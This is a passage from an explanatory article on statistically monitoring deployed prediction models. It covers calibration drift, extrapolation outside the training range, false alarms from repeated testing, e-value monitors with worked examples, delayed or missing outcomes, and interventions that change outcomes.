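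In practice, several kinds of change often happen at once. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Their discrimination stayed stable while their calibration deteriorated, because both the event rate and the link between predictors and outcome had shifted. A fixed threshold can also stop working while discrimination stays stable, for example if an ageing sensor lowers all the scores without changing their order.

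### Outside the range of the training data

No model can be right for every input if some inputs are unlike anything in its training data. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) demonstrated this in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, using an artificial problem with one input variable. They trained models on data from a limited range, then tested them inside and outside that range. The true curve was the same in both tests, so only the inputs changed.

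They compared four methods:

- a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby inputs have similar outcomes;
- a neural network with conformal intervals;
- a Bayesian neural network, which treats its own weights as uncertain;
- an ensemble of networks whose training pushes them to differ.

Inside the training range, all four methods had coverage close to the stated level. The pulls, as physicists call errors divided by their stated standard deviations, were centred on zero with a spread of about one, as they should be. When the researchers included test points from outside the range, coverage clearly departed from the stated level for every method, and the pull distributions became wider and distorted.

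The four methods looked almost equally good inside the range of the toy problem but gave visibly different intervals outside it, where the width depends on each method's assumptions instead of on data. A toy problem can't show how badly a real model would do, but this result means that good coverage gives no reason to trust any of the methods on new kinds of input. Users also can't rely on the stated uncertainty to rise on such inputs as a warning, since whether it does depends on the method, as Haußmann and colleagues note.

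Engineers can check whether new inputs lie within the tested range. This doesn't require known outcomes, so it can start on the first day of deployment. The check is harder with many input variables, because each value can be within its tested range even when the combination was never tested.

### Why repeated tests reject good models

The obvious response to all this is to keep testing as outcomes arrive. But an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a perfect model only if the analyst decides in advance when to run it, and runs it once. An analyst who tests all the data so far every month, and stops at the first rejection, gives chance a new opportunity each time. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a paper from 1978, gives the resulting error rates for equally spaced tests on a growing set of data:

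| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false rejection | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

If testing never ends, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100%. A Bonferroni correction doesn't help much, because it requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and a monitor may run for years. An auditor can't detect the problem from the data alone. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that one has to know how the analyst decided when to stop.

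Waiting until a planned test date can hide miscalibration. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If she sees a strong bias after six months and tests then, an ordinary p-value is no longer valid, because the data influenced when she tested. If she waits the full year, the bias may reverse in the second half, and the PIT values for the whole year may look uniform.

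### E-values

An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the model is calibrated. Large values are evidence against the model. An e-value can be thought of as the payout in pounds from a one-pound bet against the model, which is at most one pound on average if the model is calibrated.

Take a model that issues 90% intervals, and suppose the worry is that they really contain only 80% of outcomes. Each new outcome contributes the ratio of its probability under the 80% alternative to its probability under the stated 90%:

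miss: 0.2 / 0.1 = 2

hit: 0.8 / 0.9 = 8/9.

If the 90% is right, the average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, as the definition requires. The monitor starts at 1 and multiplies by the new factor after each outcome. A result known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that, for a calibrated model,

P(the product ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the limit is 20. The analyst can check after every outcome for as long as the model is in use, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. Four misses in a row take the product from 1 to 16, and a fifth takes it to 32 and raises the alarm. If three hits occur before the fifth miss, the product still reaches 22.5, but with four hits it ends just below 20.

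A poorly chosen alternative may delay detection or prevent it, which Valentin lists among the method's limitations. Here, one miss cancels about six hits, so the product tends to grow only if the true coverage is below about 85.5%. The alarm comes after roughly 75 forecasts on average at a true coverage of 80%, and after roughly 275 at 84%. A model with 87% coverage will probably never trigger it, although its intervals miss 30% more outcomes than stated.

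A long good period also slows the monitor down. After 100 forecasts with the expected ten misses, the product is about 0.026, and it would take ten misses in a row to reach 20. An engineer can reduce this delay by planning to average several products that start in different months, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. Averaging can also combine several coverage levels without a Bonferroni correction. In both cases, a single product has to rise higher than 20 to raise the alarm by itself.

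E-values are usually more conservative than they need to be. In a simulated trial with no real effect, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found that checking an ordinary 5% test 100 times produced a false rejection 37.6% of the time, while three e-value tests did so about 2% of the time. The e-value rate is below 5% partly because the guarantee covers monitoring that never ends, while real monitoring does end. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) identifies another cause, which is that the product can jump well past the limit, as it does from 16 to 32 in the example. Being this conservative makes detection slower than with a single test at a well-chosen time.

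### What running monitors have caught

Valentin computed such a product for the year of temperature forecasts that had passed the one-sided test of the folded PIT. For the 90% intervals, the product rose above 20 between day 100 and day 150, during a run of misses, and then fell again. The later fall doesn't cancel the alarm. The product is valid evidence only if each interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome whatever happened before, which is more than the ordinary coverage check requires. An alarm can therefore mean that misses come in clusters, even if the coverage for the whole year is about right.

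Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, monitored monthly forecasts from several economic models. They fitted a curve to the earlier PIT values and used its height at each new value as the next factor, instead of fixing an alternative in advance. For one model's one-month forecasts in the euro area, an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole record did not detect miscalibration (p = 0.815). The running product stayed near 1 for most of the record, then rose sharply from late 2022 and reached about ten million. The model's forecasts had been calibrated for years but understated the uncertainty after the pandemic.

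However, an alternative learned from past errors can be out of date. The same type of model produced US forecasts that were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The product climbed to about 10,000 and then fell, because the fitted curve still reflected the earlier, overly wide forecasts. Grob and colleagues stress that the fall didn't mean the forecasts had improved.

Valentin's second experiment used a simulated robot that estimates its position from its distance to known beacons. The robot drifts slightly as it moves, but its software doesn't account for this, so its cloud of 500 guesses can be in the wrong place. At each step, the monitor checked the cloud's 90% interval in one random direction, as described earlier, and updated the product. The experiment included 20 runs of 500 steps for each amount of drift.

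| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm, where there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | – |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | 143 |

The monitor responds earlier and more often as the drift grows, which Valentin considers the behaviour a safety case needs. But 11 of the 20 runs with the worst drift ended without an alarm. With so few runs, the real detection rate at that level of drift could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. An engineer couldn't rely on this monitor alone to catch the drift within 500 steps.

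The absence of alarms under mild drift is also hard to interpret. Valentin treats it as matching the permitted false alarm rate, but the software was wrong in those runs too. The intervals may still have been nearly right, in which case the monitor was correct not to raise an alarm, or the monitor may have been too insensitive. Valentin doesn't report the alternative coverage, so we can't tell how large an error the monitor could have found. The random directions also dilute the signal, since the drift mainly affects one direction. Checking along that direction would raise the alarm sooner, but only someone who already knew about the drift could choose it.

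### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The simulation supplied the robot's true position at every step. A real robot would need a second, more accurate instrument to measure it, and many deployed models have no comparable source of true values.

Late outcomes are the easiest case. If a hospital predicts returns within 30 days, its monitor is always at least 30 days behind. The analyst should also wait the full 30 days before counting any patient. On day ten, some patients may have returned already, but any of the others still could, so counting only patients whose outcomes are known would make returns look far too common.

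Delay also complicates the running product. When an economist issues a 12-month inflation forecast in February, the outcome of January's forecast is still unknown, so the two can't be successive bets. Grob and colleagues therefore keep 12 separate products, each using every twelfth forecast. They take the highest value that each product has reached so far and average these peaks. For a 5% false alarm rate, the average must reach

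20 × e × ln 12 ≈ 135

instead of 20, where e is the constant 2.718. In one version of the test, each product also ignores its first ten outcomes while it learns an alternative. For 12-month forecasts, that means ten years without any evidence.

If outcomes never arrive, analysts often monitor the inputs instead, but a change in the inputs doesn't show whether the model has become worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate tests for changes in the data and changes in performance, and notes that performance tests require outcomes, which are often late, costly or unavailable.

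Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, try to estimate a model's current performance by reproducing the change in its data on earlier data with known outcomes. To do so, they need to know what caused the change. If the average age in a hospital's records rises, the patients may really be older, or a software fault may be entering the wrong birth dates. An analyst would imitate the first by giving older patients more weight in the earlier data, and the second by corrupting the ages while leaving the outcomes unchanged. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

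Disagreement between models is another possible signal. If several models agree on the old data but not on the new, some of them must be wrong about the new cases. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement to detect harmful changes while ignoring harmless ones, and proves that this works under certain assumptions about the change. Some such assumption is necessary because the link between inputs and outcome can change while the inputs stay the same. Every model's output then stays the same too, so a method that uses only inputs and outputs can't detect the change.

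The engineer can fix this by deliberately collecting some outcomes, for example by having a random sample of pumps inspected each month. The sample must include pumps without an alarm, because if mechanics open only flagged pumps, the engineer learns what share of alarms are correct but nothing about the faults the monitor misses.

### Outcomes that the alarm changes

When an alarm leads to effective treatment, a correct prediction can look wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients an 80% risk of septic shock under ordinary care, and early antibiotics prevent half of the 80 expected cases. Only 40 patients go into shock, so the model looks overconfident. If an analyst then lowered the predicted risk to 40%, similar patients might fall below the alarm threshold and no longer get the early antibiotics.

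Checking only the untreated patients is not enough for overall measures such as the error rate, because doctors mostly treat patients with high predicted risks, which leaves an unusually healthy group (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022). Their paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, shows that analysts can still monitor calibration on untreated patients under either of two conditions, because calibration compares patients who have the same predicted risk.

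One condition is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. This holds if doctors base the decision only on the predicted risk. If they also use other information, such as a blood test, the analyst can compare patients who match on that as well, provided the hospital recorded it.

The other condition allows doctors to act on things that nobody recorded, as long as the effect stays constant. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have that risk, but doctors notice and treat the sicker ones, so only 20% of the untreated go into shock. That 20% can't be used to check whether the prediction is right. But if the rate among the untreated later rises to 30% and the ten-point gap is unchanged, the risk for all patients with that prediction must have risen to 40%. If doctors come to trust the model more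 and treat different patients, the gap changes, and the monitor may raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

Feng and colleagues applied their monitoring method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they kept retraining it on new data. They warn that the retraining data must be separate from the monitoring data.

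None of this helps at risk levels where doctors treat everyone. The pump monitor has the same problem, because it stops every pump that scores above 0.8 and so leaves none running above that limit. Whether those scores can still be checked depends on what they estimate. If a score estimates the chance that the pump is faulty now, a mechanic can open the stopped pump and look. If it estimates the chance that the pump will fail within a week, an inspection can reveal wear but can't show whether the pump would have lasted the week had it kept running.

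The engineer can still see and count failures that occur without an alarm. To learn what would have happened above the limit, the engineer could run the monitor in what Herd and colleagues call shadow mode, where it calculates scores but has no effect on the system. This is reasonable while an older safety mechanism still protects the pumps, but much harder to justify once the new monitor is the only protection.
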